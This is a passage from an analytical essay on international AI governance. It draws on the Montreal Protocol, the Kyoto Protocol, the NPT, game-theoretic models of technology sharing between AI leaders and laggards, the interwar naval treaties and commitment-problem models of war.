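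Members met in London in June 1990 to revise the terms. Under the bargain described by Dialogue Earth, rich countries would eliminate CFCs in the 1990s and pay into the Fund, and developing countries would eliminate CFCs ten years later. The delegations argued for days over how developing countries would obtain the new technology. After they agreed on wording, China's delegation and then India's environment minister, Maneka Gandhi, said they would recommend joining, the Los Angeles Times (1990) reported.

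A year later, China announced that it would join. The parties had just agreed to enlarge the interim Fund to $200 million, according to Hansard (1991), the record of the British parliament, and the treaty had more than 70 members. India joined in 1992. It expected payments from the Fund, and it could not sell CFCs to members, so its potential export market was shrinking.

It is hard to say which term mattered most. Pfluger (2010), in *Why the Montreal Protocol Is Not a Template for Multilateral Environmental Agreements*, credits the Fund and the transfer of technology. Barrett calls the trade restrictions the main incentive. The timing favours Pfluger, since the restrictions brought in neither country for three years, whereas the Fund changed both delegations' minds within days. But the restrictions were a weaker threat in 1987, when there were fewer members to trade with, so the Fund may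 have supplied only the last part of the incentive the two countries needed.

The Fund then fell short of what it had promised. UNEP's *Report of the 4th Meeting of the Parties* records that in 1992 developing countries were worried that many contributors had not paid, while other members were pushing for a faster phase-out. According to Sharma's *The phase continues* (1995), India expected about $2 billion but had received just over $10 million by mid-1995. India also faced a proposal to outlaw its CFC exports to other developing countries.

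India stayed in the treaty anyway. This is weak evidence of the treaty's strength, because India's own limits had not yet begun and membership still required very little of it. The grace period made the treaty easy to join, but it gave countries the benefits first and the burdens later, which is the reverse of backloading. On its own, this would have tempted them to leave as soon as the limits took effect.

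The limits took effect in July 1999, when developing countries had to freeze production and consumption of CFCs at their 1995–97 average. Down To Earth's *Ozone protection* (1999) reported that many were late, but none withdrew. By then the Fund had paid out $876 million to 110 countries. A country that left would have lost any further payments and would have been making CFCs that most of the world had stopped buying.

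This is the main difference from the two-developer example, where B's outside option grew by 10 percent a year. China and India grew quickly too, but their growth did not make leaving more attractive. The market for CFCs shrank as more countries joined, and a country that exported more refrigerators each year had more to lose from a ban on those containing CFCs. By the time the limits applied, the participation constraint was probably easier to meet than it had been in 1990.

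### Illegal production in eastern China

Staying in the treaty did not guarantee compliance. The Protocol had banned production of CFC-11 in 2010, but in 2018 scientists reported that emissions had been rising for about five years. Someone appeared to be making it again, probably for insulating foam, according to NRDC's *Emissions of Ozone-Destroying CFC-11 Back on Decline (Pt. I)*.

Researchers used measurements taken outside China to trace much of the gas. Monitoring stations at Gosan in South Korea and Hateruma in Japan measure the air frequently, and computer models of how the air moves can estimate where a pollutant came from. By 2019, researchers had traced at least 40 to 60 percent of the global increase to the area in and around the provinces of Shandong and Hebei, Inside Climate News reported in *Scientists Track a Banned Climate Pollutant's Mysterious Rise to East China*.

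Chinese authorities told the other parties that factory inspections had found banned chemicals, but in far smaller amounts than the measurements implied. They also reported arrests, seizures and the demolition of production facilities, according to the science news service idw. Emissions then fell quickly. *A decline in emissions of CFC-11 and related chemicals from eastern China* (Park and colleagues, 2021) estimated that the region released about 5,000 tonnes in 2019, less than the roughly 7,200 tonnes a year it released before the rise. *A decline in global CFC-11 emissions during 2018−2019* (Montzka, Dutton and colleagues, 2021) found that emissions also fell worldwide. Science News attributed about 60 percent of that global fall to eastern China.

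NASA Earth Observatory's *Tracing Changes in Ozone-Depleting Chemicals* notes that some of the emissions remain unexplained because the monitoring network has gaps. The parties have since begun to extend the network.

Matt Rigby, one of the scientists, praised the parties for acting within about two years of the discovery. But the illegal production had gone on for several years before that, and China's own reporting had not revealed it. The case also shows a gap in Barrett's argument that compliance follows automatically once a treaty can stop its members from leaving. China had strong reasons to stay in, but those gave a foam manufacturer little reason to obey the ban when nobody was watching, so even a government that wants to comply has to police its own companies.

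### Kyoto and Canada's withdrawal

The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 limited greenhouse gas emissions but had no trade restrictions like Montreal's. It required industrialised countries to cut emissions by about 5 percent on average for 2008 to 2012, and required no cuts from developing countries. The US Senate had approved the Montreal Protocol unanimously. *Of Montreal and Kyoto* (Sunstein, 2007) recounts that President George W. Bush could point to a 95–0 Senate vote in opposing Kyoto.

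The American refusal also weakened the terms for everyone else. Canada and Japan, worried about leakage, would ratify only if they got generous credit for the carbon their forests absorb. The other members had to accept looser limits to keep those two countries in.

The Kyoto Protocol's penalty for missing an emissions target looked severe, but countries could avoid it. A country that emitted 100 tonnes too much had to cut an extra 130 tonnes in the next period. But each country had to agree to its own limit for that period, so an offender could demand a limit generous enough to cancel the penalty. It could also miss the next target and carry the unmet cuts forward again. The other members could suspend an offender's right to trade emission permits, but this would have moved permit prices and hurt some of the countries that had complied. Barrett contrasts this with a trade dispute in which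 the European Union threatened to respond to illegal American steel tariffs with tariffs of its own. These would have hurt mainly the United States, which gave way before they took effect.

Under the Kyoto Protocol, Canada had promised to cut its emissions to 6 percent below the 1990 level. By 2005 they were about 30 percentage points above that target. In December 2011 the government announced that it would leave the Protocol, and the withdrawal took effect a year later. Canada faced no trade restrictions and never had to make the extra cuts. Inspectors could not have helped, because Canada's excess emissions were already public and its withdrawal was legal.

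India's later choices suggest that its record under the Montreal Protocol had more to do with incentives than with a general willingness to accept limits. In 2015, shortly before it signed the Paris climate agreement, India announced plans to double its coal production. Inside Climate News points out that the Paris agreement gave India no compelling reason to look for alternatives.

### What an AI agreement would share with Montreal

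Trade restrictions could work for AI in much the same way. If a country holds its own developers to a strict safety specification, it protects their business by shutting out foreign developers that ignore the specification, so its threat to shut them out is believable. There are also few leading AI powers, which helps in Barrett's model, although the model assumes that payoffs stay fixed over time.

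The restrictions would have a serious gap, because a country that left an AI agreement could use its models at home and export the results. A regulator can probably identify an AI service that comes from a banned developer, just as customs officers can identify a refrigerator that contains CFCs. But neither can easily tell whether a foreign company used a banned model to design a drug or write its software. The same difficulty led the parties to drop the ban on goods made with CFCs but not containing them.

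Cheap substitutes were a much bigger advantage, and AI developers have nothing comparable. A refrigerator with a different coolant still keeps food cold, so the Fund needed to pay only the difference in cost. The companies that made CFCs were the best placed to make the replacements, and the treaty gave them a new market as it closed the old one. Barrett argues that every industrial country would have wanted to ban CFCs even if no other country did. Negotiators still had to bring in poorer countries and prevent leakage, but that was far easier than persuading rich countries to act against their own interests.

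A developer that stops at a capability limit has only a weaker model to sell. If its rivals keep advancing, it gives up more each year by holding back, and the payment needed to keep it in the agreement rises too. The closest equivalent to a new coolant would be a method that makes powerful systems safe without making them much slower or more expensive. Governments could fund research into such methods and share the results with every member. An agreement to adopt such a method would resemble the Montreal Protocol much more closely than an agreement to stop at a capability limit.

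The reward for cheating was also modest. A factory that used illegal CFC-11 could save money on foam, but it could not give its country a lasting advantage over others. The damage also built up slowly, and after years of illegal production the ozone hole was still on track to close within 50 years. A party that broke an AI agreement to pull ahead could gain far more, and the others might have only months to respond, in which case a two-year investigation would come too late.

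Scientists in Korea and Japan could gather some of the evidence against the CFC-11 producers without China's permission, because the gas drifted across the sea. A secret training run leaves much fainter traces outside the data centre, such as its electricity use, which do not show what the developer is training. The parties to an AI agreement would probably need access to each other's computing facilities, which a rival state has many more reasons to refuse.

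## The nuclear bargain of restraint for shared technology

The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), the main international agreement against the spread of nuclear weapons, opened for signature in 1968 and came into force in 1970. By 2010 it had 189 members, more than any other disarmament agreement, according to UNODA (2010), the United Nations disarmament office. Most members have renounced nuclear weapons, and in return they receive help with nuclear power and a promise of disarmament talks. Unlike the Montreal Protocol, which paid for a harmless substitute, the NPT offers countries technology closely related to what they gave up. An AI agreement may also have to offer technology closely related to what it restricts.

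### The terms of the treaty

The treaty counts a country as a nuclear-weapon state if it exploded a nuclear device before 1967. That covers the United States, the Soviet Union (now Russia), Britain, France and China. Every other member promises not to make or acquire nuclear weapons. It must also let the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) check that none of its civilian nuclear material goes into weapons.

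Under the *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*, as published by UNODA, the nuclear-weapon states promise not to give anyone nuclear weapons or help other countries build them. Article IV commits all members to "the fullest possible exchange" of equipment, materials and information for peaceful uses. Article VI commits them to negotiate in good faith on an early end to the nuclear arms race and on disarmament, but sets no deadline and no number of weapons to destroy.

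A member of the NPT can leave on three months' notice if it decides that extraordinary events have endangered its supreme interests, and no one else has to agree. Nielsen and Simpson (2004) trace this clause to the 1963 treaty that banned most nuclear tests. The NPT's negotiators added a requirement that a departing state also notify the UN Security Council and explain its reasons. These conditions give the other members some time to respond, but they can't stop a state from leaving.

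The treaty originally ran for 25 years, after which a majority of members would decide whether to extend it. On 11 May 1995 they extended it indefinitely. The same conference set up procedures for judging how well the treaty was working and adopted a resolution for a Middle East free of nuclear weapons, according to America's Best History. The indefinite extension meant that the non-nuclear states could no longer refuse to renew the treaty over the nuclear states' failure to disarm, which left withdrawal as their main threat.

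By 2016, only North Korea had announced its withdrawal from the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which it did in 2003. It had joined in 1985 but never came into compliance, and it tested its first nuclear weapon in 2006, according to doc.surf's *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons*.

### A race in which the leader can share its discoveries

*The IAEA Solution* (2022), by Eoghan Stafford and Robert Trager, applies this kind of bargain to two states competing to develop AI. The work is preliminary, and some of its results come from numerical calculation rather than proof.

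In the model, each state has a stock of AI knowledge, measured in discoveries. The leader starts at least one discovery ahead of the laggard. In every period, each state decides whether to do research. Research costs 1 and has a fixed chance of producing a discovery, which brings in income in every later period. If only one state has a discovery, it keeps all the income from it, and if both have it, they split the income equally. The leader therefore gives up half the income from any discovery it shares.

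Transformative AI, a breakthrough that changes the strategic situation between the two states, lies at some unknown point in this series of discoveries. Each new discovery at the frontier has the same small chance of being that breakthrough. The race ends when one state reaches it. In every later period, that state receives a benefit and the other suffers a loss.

Any research a state does may also cause a failure, such as an accident, that harms both states equally. A state that instead receives a discovery from its rival avoids this risk, because the rival has already tested the discovery.

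Under the pact, the laggard does no research. Each time the leader makes a discovery, it gives the laggard an older one, so the gap between them stays the same. The leader keeps the final discovery, transformative AI, to itself. If the leader fails to share or the laggard does research, the pact ends permanently and both states go back to pursuing their own interests, which usually means a race.

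The leader is then certain to reach transformative AI first. The laggard gets a growing stock of knowledge without paying for research, and both suffer fewer failures because only one of them is experimenting. The constant gap also avoids the problem that ended the agreement between A and B, where B's outside option outgrew what A could offer. In this model the leader's knowledge keeps growing, but each state faces the same choice in every period, so if the dynamic participation constraint holds at the start, it holds until transformative AI arrives.

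### Neither too close nor too far behind

In one computed example, a state that does research makes a discovery in 40 percent of periods, and one frontier discovery in ten is transformative AI. A discovery brings in 0.9 a period. Each state that does research causes failures that lower both states' payoffs by an average of 0.25 a period. The winner of the race gains 1 a period, the loser loses 4, and the discount factor is 0.95.

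Stafford and Trager find that with these numbers the pact works only if the laggard is exactly two discoveries behind. The table uses the same numbers to show how much each state gains by keeping to the pact instead of racing. It measures the leader's gain just after the leader makes a discovery, when it must decide whether to share.

| Laggard's distance behind | Its chance of winning a race | Laggard's gain from the pact | Leader's gain from the pact | Result |
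|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 discovery | 35% | −4.1 | 3.3 | Laggard races |
| 2 discoveries | 24% | 2.2 | 0.8 | Pact holds |
| 3 discoveries | 17% | 5.8 | −0.5 | Leader stops sharing |

A laggard one discovery behind has too good a chance of winning to give up. At three discoveries behind, it would gladly accept the pact, but it is no longer enough of a threat to the leader. Each discovery the leader hands over lowers its payoff by 0.45 a period, for a discounted total of 9. The leader will accept that reduction only if it has a real fear of losing.

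In the model, lower stakes prevent the pact. If the loser of the race loses 1 per period instead of 4, the laggard accepts the pact whatever the gap between them, but the leader never does, because losing would harm it less. High stakes, which people usually blame for an AI race, also give the leader in the model a reason to share its technology in exchange for the laggard's restraint.

The gap doesn't always need to be in a middle range. If ordinary discoveries are worth little, a laggard that is far enough behind gives up the race whether or not the leader shares. If failures are damaging enough, even a leader that is very far ahead will share to stop the laggard from experimenting. If ordinary discoveries are worth too much, both states race whatever the size of the gap.

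A middle range appears when discoveries are frequent and moderately valuable, the stakes are high, and each discovery is unlikely to be transformative AI. The model keeps the chance that a discovery is transformative AI constant, but real states might come to believe that transformative AI was close. The laggard would then have less future help to lose by starting to race.

### Why cash may not work

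A seemingly simpler deal, in which the leader pays the laggard to abstain, weakens as the leader's discoveries widen the gap, because the most the leader is willing to pay falls with its risk of losing a race. Suppose the laggard would give up any race once it was six discoveries behind. The leader can then stop paying at six, because the laggard will abstain for free. A laggard that is five behind knows that the next discovery will end the payments, so it starts racing while it still has some chance. The leader expects this and stops paying at five. The same reasoning applies at four and at each smaller gap, so the deal fails from the moment it is signed, as an agreement with a known end date can.

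A single large payment fails for a different reason, since the laggard can take the money and race anyway.

Shared knowledge avoids both problems because it keeps the laggard close enough to resume the race. In the employment contracts, a payment that improved the worker's outside option made the worker more likely to leave. Here, improving the recipient's outside option is useful because the payer is the party that cannot be trusted to keep its promise.

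Cash payments still work in some cases, including a few where sharing technology does not. If discoveries are rare, even a laggard about to lose its payments can expect to collect them for a long time. Stafford and Trager find that sharing works better than cash when ordinary discoveries come quickly but transformative AI is far off.

The threat to race forever is also not renegotiation-proof, a weakness Barrett found in treaty punishments. When the two states are two discoveries apart, both would be better off if the leader handed over a withheld discovery late than if they started a race.

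### When one side cannot see what the other is doing

The model so far assumes that each state can see everything the other does. In one extension, the leader cannot tell whether the laggard is doing research. A laggard that cheats still receives the leader's older discoveries, so it never falls further behind than when it signed, and it might reach transformative AI first. But it can't make much use of its own discoveries without revealing that it cheated, and a failure in a secret project would also reveal the cheating.

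For some parameter values the laggard would cheat, and a leader that foresees this refuses to sign. For others the laggard complies even without monitoring, because research is expensive and the leader already supplies it with new technology. Compliance is more likely when transformative AI is far off or when failures are frequent or damaging.

Another extension lets the leader hide its discoveries. The laggard then can't demand one old discovery for every new one, so the two agree that the leader will hand one over at fixed intervals. The gap between them drifts because discoveries arrive at random. If the leader has a 40 percent chance of making a discovery each period, it has about an 8 percent chance of making none in five periods. If its lead disappears, it has nothing to hand over on the next due date. The laggard can't distinguish bad luck from cheating, so the pact ends.

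Both states are still willing to sign for some parameter values. But each extension hides only one state's actions, so neither extension shows that a pact could survive if both states' actions were hidden.

### How well the treaty fits the model

By the end of 1966, the United States and the Soviet Union had agreed that the NPT should stop the transfer of nuclear weapons technology to other countries, without offering those countries much in return. Stafford and Trager recount that many of these countries objected, including several that American intelligence had judged capable of building a bomb within a decade. The superpowers began revising the draft in late 1967, and the version that the UN General Assembly approved in June 1968 promised help with civilian nuclear technology.

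Stafford and Trager place these countries in the middle range, close enough to a bomb for the superpowers to take them seriously but not so close that they would refuse any deal. The historian Dane Swango disputes that the treaty was a trade of this kind. He argues that the United States did not consider itself committed to helping members, and it shared nuclear technology with some countries outside the treaty.

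The gap also poorly explains which countries stayed out. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined. India and Israel fit the idea that a country close behind the leaders refuses to give up, but West Germany, Japan and Sweden could also have built weapons, and they joined. Military alliances may explain some of the difference, because a country with a powerful protector gives up less by doing without its own bomb. Trager (2022), in *The Security Governance Challenge of Emerging Technologies*, notes that security guarantees have eased the concerns of countries that renounced nuclear weapons.

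The superpowers also differed from the leader in the model because they already had the weapon. They worried about how many other countries would get it, and a country that could build one could still credibly threaten to do so, which gave the superpowers a reason to keep providing civilian help. Disarmament was a weaker promise, since the treaty set no schedule for it and a member that left in protest would have put its own nuclear supplies at risk. The two superpowers kept adding warheads to their long-range missiles for most of the Cold War, and the numbers began to fall only in the late 1980s.

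### Whether civilian help spread the bomb

The most serious objection to the bargain is that it may have helped countries build the weapons it was supposed to prevent, because nuclear power and nuclear weapons rely on some of the same knowledge and equipment. Trager acknowledges that critics blame the policy for weapons programmes that would not otherwise have existed.

Stafford and Trager cite evidence for this view. Studies by Matthew Kroenig, by Matthew Fuhrmann, and by Robert Brown and Jeffrey Kaplow suggest that countries that receive civilian nuclear help are more likely to pursue nuclear weapons and eventually to acquire them. A country that already wants a bomb has an extra reason to ask for help, so the help may not have caused all of the difference.

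Fuhrmann also found that countries that join the NPT are less likely to start a weapons programme. Rebecca Davis Gibbons found that the prospect of civilian technology persuaded some countries to join. This incentive became stronger after India's 1974 nuclear test, when most of the main suppliers began to require recipients to join non-proliferation agreements.

Sharing nuclear technology probably made it easier for a country to build a bomb while reducing the number of countries that tried. In 2004 a UN report estimated that at least 40 countries had the industry and science to build nuclear weapons at fairly short notice. Only nine countries have them today, though forecasters in the 1960s expected 25 to 30 within 20 years. The bargain was one of several reasons the number stayed low, and nobody can say how many countries would have built weapons without it.

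Iran enriched uranium almost to weapons grade without leaving the Non-Proliferation Treaty, while insisting that it did not intend to build a bomb. Rafael Grossi, the head of the IAEA, criticised this strategy in The Economist's *Arms race would start a nuclear chain reaction*, but he did not endorse American and Israeli claims that Iran was about to build a bomb.

### A leader that goes on developing

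The model's pact is an incomplete safety measure because it restrains only the laggard. In the computed example, the average harm from failures to each state falls from 0.5 a period to 0.25, but transformative AI still arrives after 25 periods on average. A race brings that date little closer as long as the leader stays ahead, because the laggard only repeats the leader's discoveries. The pact does little to help if the main danger is that someone will build transformative AI before anyone knows how to control it. Stafford and Trager accept that a complete ban may be better for the most dangerous technologies. They also point out that a leader with no close rival would be under less pressure to cut corners.

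In the kind of restraint Fudenberg and Koh study, the leader holds back instead of the follower. A leader that has gone far enough beyond the safety threshold pauses, and the follower keeps developing at full speed until it catches up. The leader pauses because a disaster would destroy its own profits, so nobody has to offer it anything in return. But it gives up its lead, which the leader in Stafford and Trager's pact shares technology to protect.

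Emery-Xu, Jordan and Trager (2024), in *International governance of advancing artificial intelligence*, consider non-proliferation the only multilateral approach with a strong record of controlling powerful military technology. They find no clear case in which major powers limited their own development of such a technology when they had no ready substitute for it. An AI agreement modelled on the NPT would therefore be easier to reach than one that binds the most advanced developers, but it would leave them free to continue.

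### What an AI leader could share

*Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning and colleagues, 2025) divides what a leading AI country could offer into resources for building AI, access to finished systems, and money. The leading country could make any of these depend on the recipient's compliance with safety rules. The paper also warns that sharing can spread dangerous capabilities.

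A leader can relatively safely offer access to a model that runs on its own computers, because the laggard never receives the model and the leader can cut off access. But this has the same weakness as cash. A laggard that only rents AI falls further behind in its ability to build it, and a leader that is far enough ahead could end the service without provoking a race. Training methods and the numerical weights that make up a trained model are the most dangerous things to share, but the laggard could rely more on a promise of them, because what it had already received would help it race if the leader stopped sharing.

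Sharing safety research might be a reasonable compromise. Trager recounts that during the Cold War the United States developed a lock that prevents unauthorised people from arming a nuclear weapon, and shared it with the Soviet Union. Sharing AI safety methods could likewise reduce failures that harm both sides. But *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025) warns that joint safety research can also advance capabilities, reveal sensitive information or create opportunities for harm. For example, a technique that makes a model follow instructions more reliably may also make it better at designing weapons. If the leader shared only methods without these risks, the laggard might not consider them valuable enough to give up its own research in exchange.

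Power stations and bombs need uranium enriched to very different levels, which helps nuclear inspectors. AI has no comparable dividing line, so a leader that shares a system for discovering drugs may also be sharing the means to discover poisons. Emery-Xu and colleagues describe a small drug company whose researchers used AI to search for toxic molecules. Within hours they had found 40,000 potential toxins, some of them known nerve agents and many predicted to be far deadlier.

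Horowitz and Kahn (2025), in *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance*, argue that the nuclear comparison inflates expectations and distracts from practical, sector-specific rules. The comparison is stronger for hardware. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) reports that many steps in the AI supply chain involve only one to three companies, while controlled nuclear dual-use goods each have 6 to 59 manufacturers. So it may be easier to control who can build advanced AI than to separate its safe uses from its dangerous ones.

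Even a well-chosen incentive is weak if the laggard can get the same thing elsewhere. Civilian nuclear help became a strong reason to join the NPT once most suppliers attached the same conditions to it. AI suppliers, however, are currently competing. In July 2025, China proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization that would share technology, shortly after the United States had dropped planned rules on the spread of AI, according to the National Institute for Public Policy (NIPP). According to *Trump, U.S.-China competition, and the future of technology transfer* (2025), this rivalry is likely to help poorer countries bargain for technology. That would benefit those countries but make it harder for either supplier to demand restraint in return.

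### The laggard's route to a breakout

Sharing shortens the time a laggard would need for a breakout, compared with paying it in cash. Suppose the laggard in the computed example starts two discoveries behind and the leader then makes eight more. Under the pact, the laggard stays two behind and could reach the leader's current level with about 5 periods of research. If the leader had paid cash instead, the laggard would be ten behind and would need about 25. Some knowledge would spread without any agreement, as *Agreements Have a Clock* assumes, so the real difference might be smaller.

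Moving closer to the frontier could also make a laggard more or less careful. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a related model of technology races, finds that when rivals are only moderately hostile, the laggard uses a risky technology only if it catches up with the leader. Helping it catch up could then increase the danger to both. When rivals are more hostile, catching up can reduce the danger by giving the laggard less reason to take risks.

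The NPT relies on inspections to detect a breakout and on a three-month notice period to give the other members some warning. North Korea took more than three years to test a weapon after it announced its withdrawal, although it had begun preparing while still a member. An AI laggard with its own chips and the leader's recent training methods might need only months after withdrawing. Inspectors would have to look for secret research throughout the agreement, because a notice period would give the others too little time.

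The leader could try to protect itself from a breakout by sharing only older discoveries, which would keep the laggard further behind. But the leader keeps sharing because the laggard could resume the race, and a larger lead weakens that threat. In the computed example, a leader that increased its lead from two discoveries to three would be safer from a breakout, but it would then do better to stop sharing altogether.

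## The naval limits that Japan outgrew

North Korea's withdrawal left the NPT in force for everyone else, but when Japan left the naval treaties of the 1920s and 1930s, the limits ended for every member. Japan left openly and gave the two years' notice that the first treaty required. By then its navy had grown, and officers who hated the limits had taken control of it.

### The bargain of 1922

After the First World War, the United States, Britain and Japan were building battleships they could hardly afford. Japan's navy took about a third of the national budget. On 6 February 1922 the three countries, along with France and Italy, signed the Washington Naval Treaty, which capped the total tonnage of each country's capital ships (battleships and battlecruisers) and aircraft carriers.

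| Country | Capital ships (tons) | Aircraft carriers (tons) |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 525,000 | 135,000 |
| Britain | 525,000 | 135,000 |
| Japan | 315,000 | 81,000 |
| France | 175,000 | 60,000 |
| Italy | 175,000 | 60,000 |

No new battleship could exceed 35,000 tons or carry guns larger than 16 inches, and, with a few exceptions, nobody could start building one for ten years.

Japan's naval staff had wanted 70 percent of the American tonnage in capital ships, but got 60. The difference mattered to them because they believed an attacking fleet had to be about 1.5 times the size of the defender's to win. The American fleet would be 1.43 times the size of Japan's at 70 percent, and 1.67 times at 60 percent. American codebreakers had read Tokyo's instructions to its delegation, so the American negotiators knew Japan would settle for 60.

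In return, Japan obtained a freeze on fortifications in the western Pacific. The United States could not strengthen its bases in the Philippines or Guam, and Britain could not strengthen Hong Kong. Japan accepted the same rule for Taiwan and several groups of islands. A fleet that crosses an ocean is weaker in battle if it has no well-equipped base at the other end, so the freeze made up for some of the ten points Japan did not get.

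Katō Tomosaburō, the navy minister who led Japan's delegation, also reasoned that without a treaty the Americans could outbuild Japan by much more than five to three. The treaty's ratio was unpopular, but it was better for Japan than the alternative, an arms race against a far richer country.

The treaty was to run until 31 December 1936. Any member could end it on that date by giving at least two years' notice. If nobody did, it would continue until two years after somebody gave notice. One country's notice would end the treaty for all five, and they had to meet within a year of receiving it. Since a battleship took about four years to build, two years' notice gave the other members ample time to start their own before anyone could finish a new one.

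### Ships that the treaty left out

The Washington treaty limited each cruiser to 10,000 tons and 8-inch guns, but it did not limit how many cruisers, destroyers or submarines a country could build. Navies that could no longer build battleships spent the money on cruisers, and Japan was among the quickest. A conference in Geneva in 1927 tried to set totals for all three types, but France and Italy refused to attend, and Britain and the United States could not agree about cruisers.

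The London Naval Treaty of April 1930 extended limits to cruisers, destroyers and submarines for the three largest navies. Japan could have 60 percent of the American tonnage in heavy cruisers, 70 percent in light cruisers and destroyers, and equal tonnage in submarines. Japan's total across these classes came to almost exactly the 70 percent that its navy had always asked for. The Americans also agreed to build their last few heavy cruisers slowly, so that Japan would stay near 70 percent in that class until the treaty expired.

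This offer was less generous than it looked, because Japan had already built or started all twelve heavy cruisers the treaty allowed it, while the United States had only a few in service and could have up to eighteen. Japan's navy had to stop building in the one class where it was ahead, and then let the Americans overtake it.

The new limits also had loopholes. They did not apply to most ships below 600 tons, so Japan designed torpedo boats just under that size and gave them the weapons of a larger ship. One of them, the *Tomozuru*, capsized in a storm in 1934. Japan also designed its *Mogami*-class light cruisers so that the navy could later refit them with 8-inch guns, which it did after the treaties ended. Hidden growth of this kind, which leaves the visible gap between parties unchanged, is an even greater problem for a pause on AI.

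### The demand for parity

The London treaty split the Japanese navy. Officers who supported the limits became known as the Treaty Faction, and their opponents, led by Admiral Katō Kanji, as the Fleet Faction. Prime Minister Hamaguchi Osachi overrode the naval staff and secured ratification. His critics accused him of usurping the emperor's command of the armed forces. In November 1930 a gunman shot him, and he died the following year. In May 1932 a group of young naval officers murdered another prime minister, Inukai Tsuyoshi. Over the next two years, Navy Minister Ōsumi Mineo forced many of the Treaty Faction's leaders into retirement.

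Japan's army seized Manchuria in 1931, and in 1933 Japan announced that it would leave the League of Nations. At talks in London in late 1934, Japan demanded the same total tonnage as Britain and the United States, but both refused. On 29 December 1934, two days before the deadline, Japan gave notice that it was ending the Washington treaty.

The members met again in London in December 1935, and Japan walked out in January. In March, the United States, Britain and France signed a weaker treaty that restricted the size of ships but not their total tonnage. The old limits expired on 31 December 1936. Less than a year later, Japan began building the *Yamato*, a battleship of about 64,000 tons with 18-inch guns.

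### How much of this growth explains

Growth partly explains why Japan rejected the naval limits. By 1934 it had experienced shipyards, a strong force of cruisers and carriers, and an industry that was recovering early from the Depression. It had also built close to its limits while the United States had stayed well below its own, so the real balance was better for Japan than the official ratio. An officer who looked at the ships in service could reasonably think that Japan had outgrown its 60 percent ratio.

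But Japan's economy was still a small fraction of America's. In the two-developer example, B leaves because it can earn more outside the agreement, whereas Japan could not get a better ratio outside the treaties if the Americans chose to build. Once they did, they soon pulled far ahead. Japan's naval staff had also wanted a 70 percent ratio before there was any treaty, so the demand came before the growth.

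Domestic politics better explains the timing. Japan accepted a ratio in 1930 and rejected one in 1934. In those four years, the group of people making its naval policy changed much more than its economic prospects relative to America's.

*War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell 2006) models how a faction can profit from a conflict that is bad for its own country. Suppose two states are dividing something worth 1, a war would destroy a fifth of it, and the first state would win with 60 percent probability. The second state expects 0.32 from war, so it will concede up to 0.68 to avoid war. The first state expects only 0.48 from war, so it should accept 0.68.

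The faction that governs the first state, however, keeps 80 percent of whatever the state gets if the faction stays in power and 20 percent if it loses power. If it has an even chance of surviving a settlement, the best settlement is worth 0.34 to it. If victory would guarantee that it stays in power, war is worth 0.38, so it chooses war. With these numbers, it chooses war whenever victory would raise its chance of staying in power from 50 percent to more than about 85 percent.

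Leaving a treaty is much less damaging than fighting a war, so the parallel is loose. But it does fit the Fleet Faction, which used its campaign against the limits to drive its rivals out of the navy.

The ship types that the first treaty left out probably had a less direct effect. While cruisers were unlimited, officers who disliked the ratio still had something to build. The London treaty limited cruisers too, and the quarrel over it gave the Fleet Faction its cause. If an AI agreement capped the computing power used to train models but not the power used to run them, developers would likely shift their spending in the same way. Adding a limit on running models later would then provoke similar opposition.

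Japan's growth seems to have made its officers confident that they could do without the treaties, and domestic politics put the most confident of them in charge. Whether a party stays in an agreement depends on who judges how it would fare outside, and the people who made that judgment for Japan in 1934 were not those who had signed in 1922.

### Why a growing party cannot promise restraint

In the Japanese case, the growing member left the agreement. Political scientists have also asked what the other side does when it sees a rival growing, and their answer is less comforting.

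In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, James Fearon (1995) asks why two sides fight when war is destructive and there is always some division of what is in dispute that both would prefer to fighting. One answer is that each side hides its strength and bluffs. The other is that they can find a good division but cannot trust each other to keep it.

Shifting power creates the second problem even when neither side hides anything. A rising state would like to promise not to use its future strength to demand more, and the declining state would like to believe it, but both know that the rising state will be able to demand more and get it once it is stronger. The declining state may therefore attack while it still has good odds. In Fearon's account, it does this because it fears the peace it will have to accept later, not necessarily because it expects the other side to attack.

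The declining state also has a commitment problem. If it could bind itself to fight later rather than give in to larger demands, its bargaining position would not worsen, and it would have no reason to fight now. But it cannot bind itself, because once it is weaker, giving in will be better than fighting.

Fearon's main example is Germany in 1914. German leaders feared the growth of Russia's army, especially because a stronger Russia would press harder in the Balkans and endanger Austria-Hungary. Russia might have liked to promise restraint there, but nobody could have enforced the promise. Fearon argues that fear of decline made German leaders more willing to risk war, though he does not think it caused the First World War on its own. He notes that they seem to have hoped at first that Russia would back down.

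### When no offer is large enough

Powell, in *Commitment Problems and Shifting Power as a Cause of Conflict*, works out how fast power has to shift before bargaining fails. Two parties divide a benefit worth 1 in every period. They can agree on today's division, but neither can commit to a later one. In each period the growing party makes an offer, and the declining party accepts it or fights. If they fight, the winner takes all of the surviving benefit from then on.

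Let δ be the discount factor, d the share of the benefits that a fight destroys, p the declining party's chance of winning now and p′ its chance in the next period. The whole stream of benefits is worth 1/(1 − δ), so fighting now is worth p(1 − d)/(1 − δ) to the declining party.

The most that the growing party can hand over today is everything there is today, which is 1. It can't credibly add much for tomorrow. By then it will be stronger, and it will offer only enough to stop the other side from fighting, which is p′(1 − d)/(1 − δ). The declining party therefore fights when

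**p(1 − d)/(1 − δ) > 1 + δp′(1 − d)/(1 − δ)**

In words, it fights when fighting now is worth more than receiving everything today plus its minimum value tomorrow.

Suppose the discount factor is 0.9, a fight destroys a fifth of the benefits, and the declining party has a 0.8 probability of winning a fight today. The whole stream of benefits is worth 10, and 8 would remain after a fight, so fighting now is worth 0.8 × 8, or 6.4, to the declining party.

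| Fall in the chance of winning by next period | Value of the best offer today | Value of fighting today | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| No fall | 6.76 | 6.4 | A bargain is possible |
| 4 points | 6.47 | 6.4 | A bargain is possible |
| 5 points | 6.40 | 6.4 | The declining party is indifferent |
| 10 points | 6.04 | 6.4 | The declining party fights |

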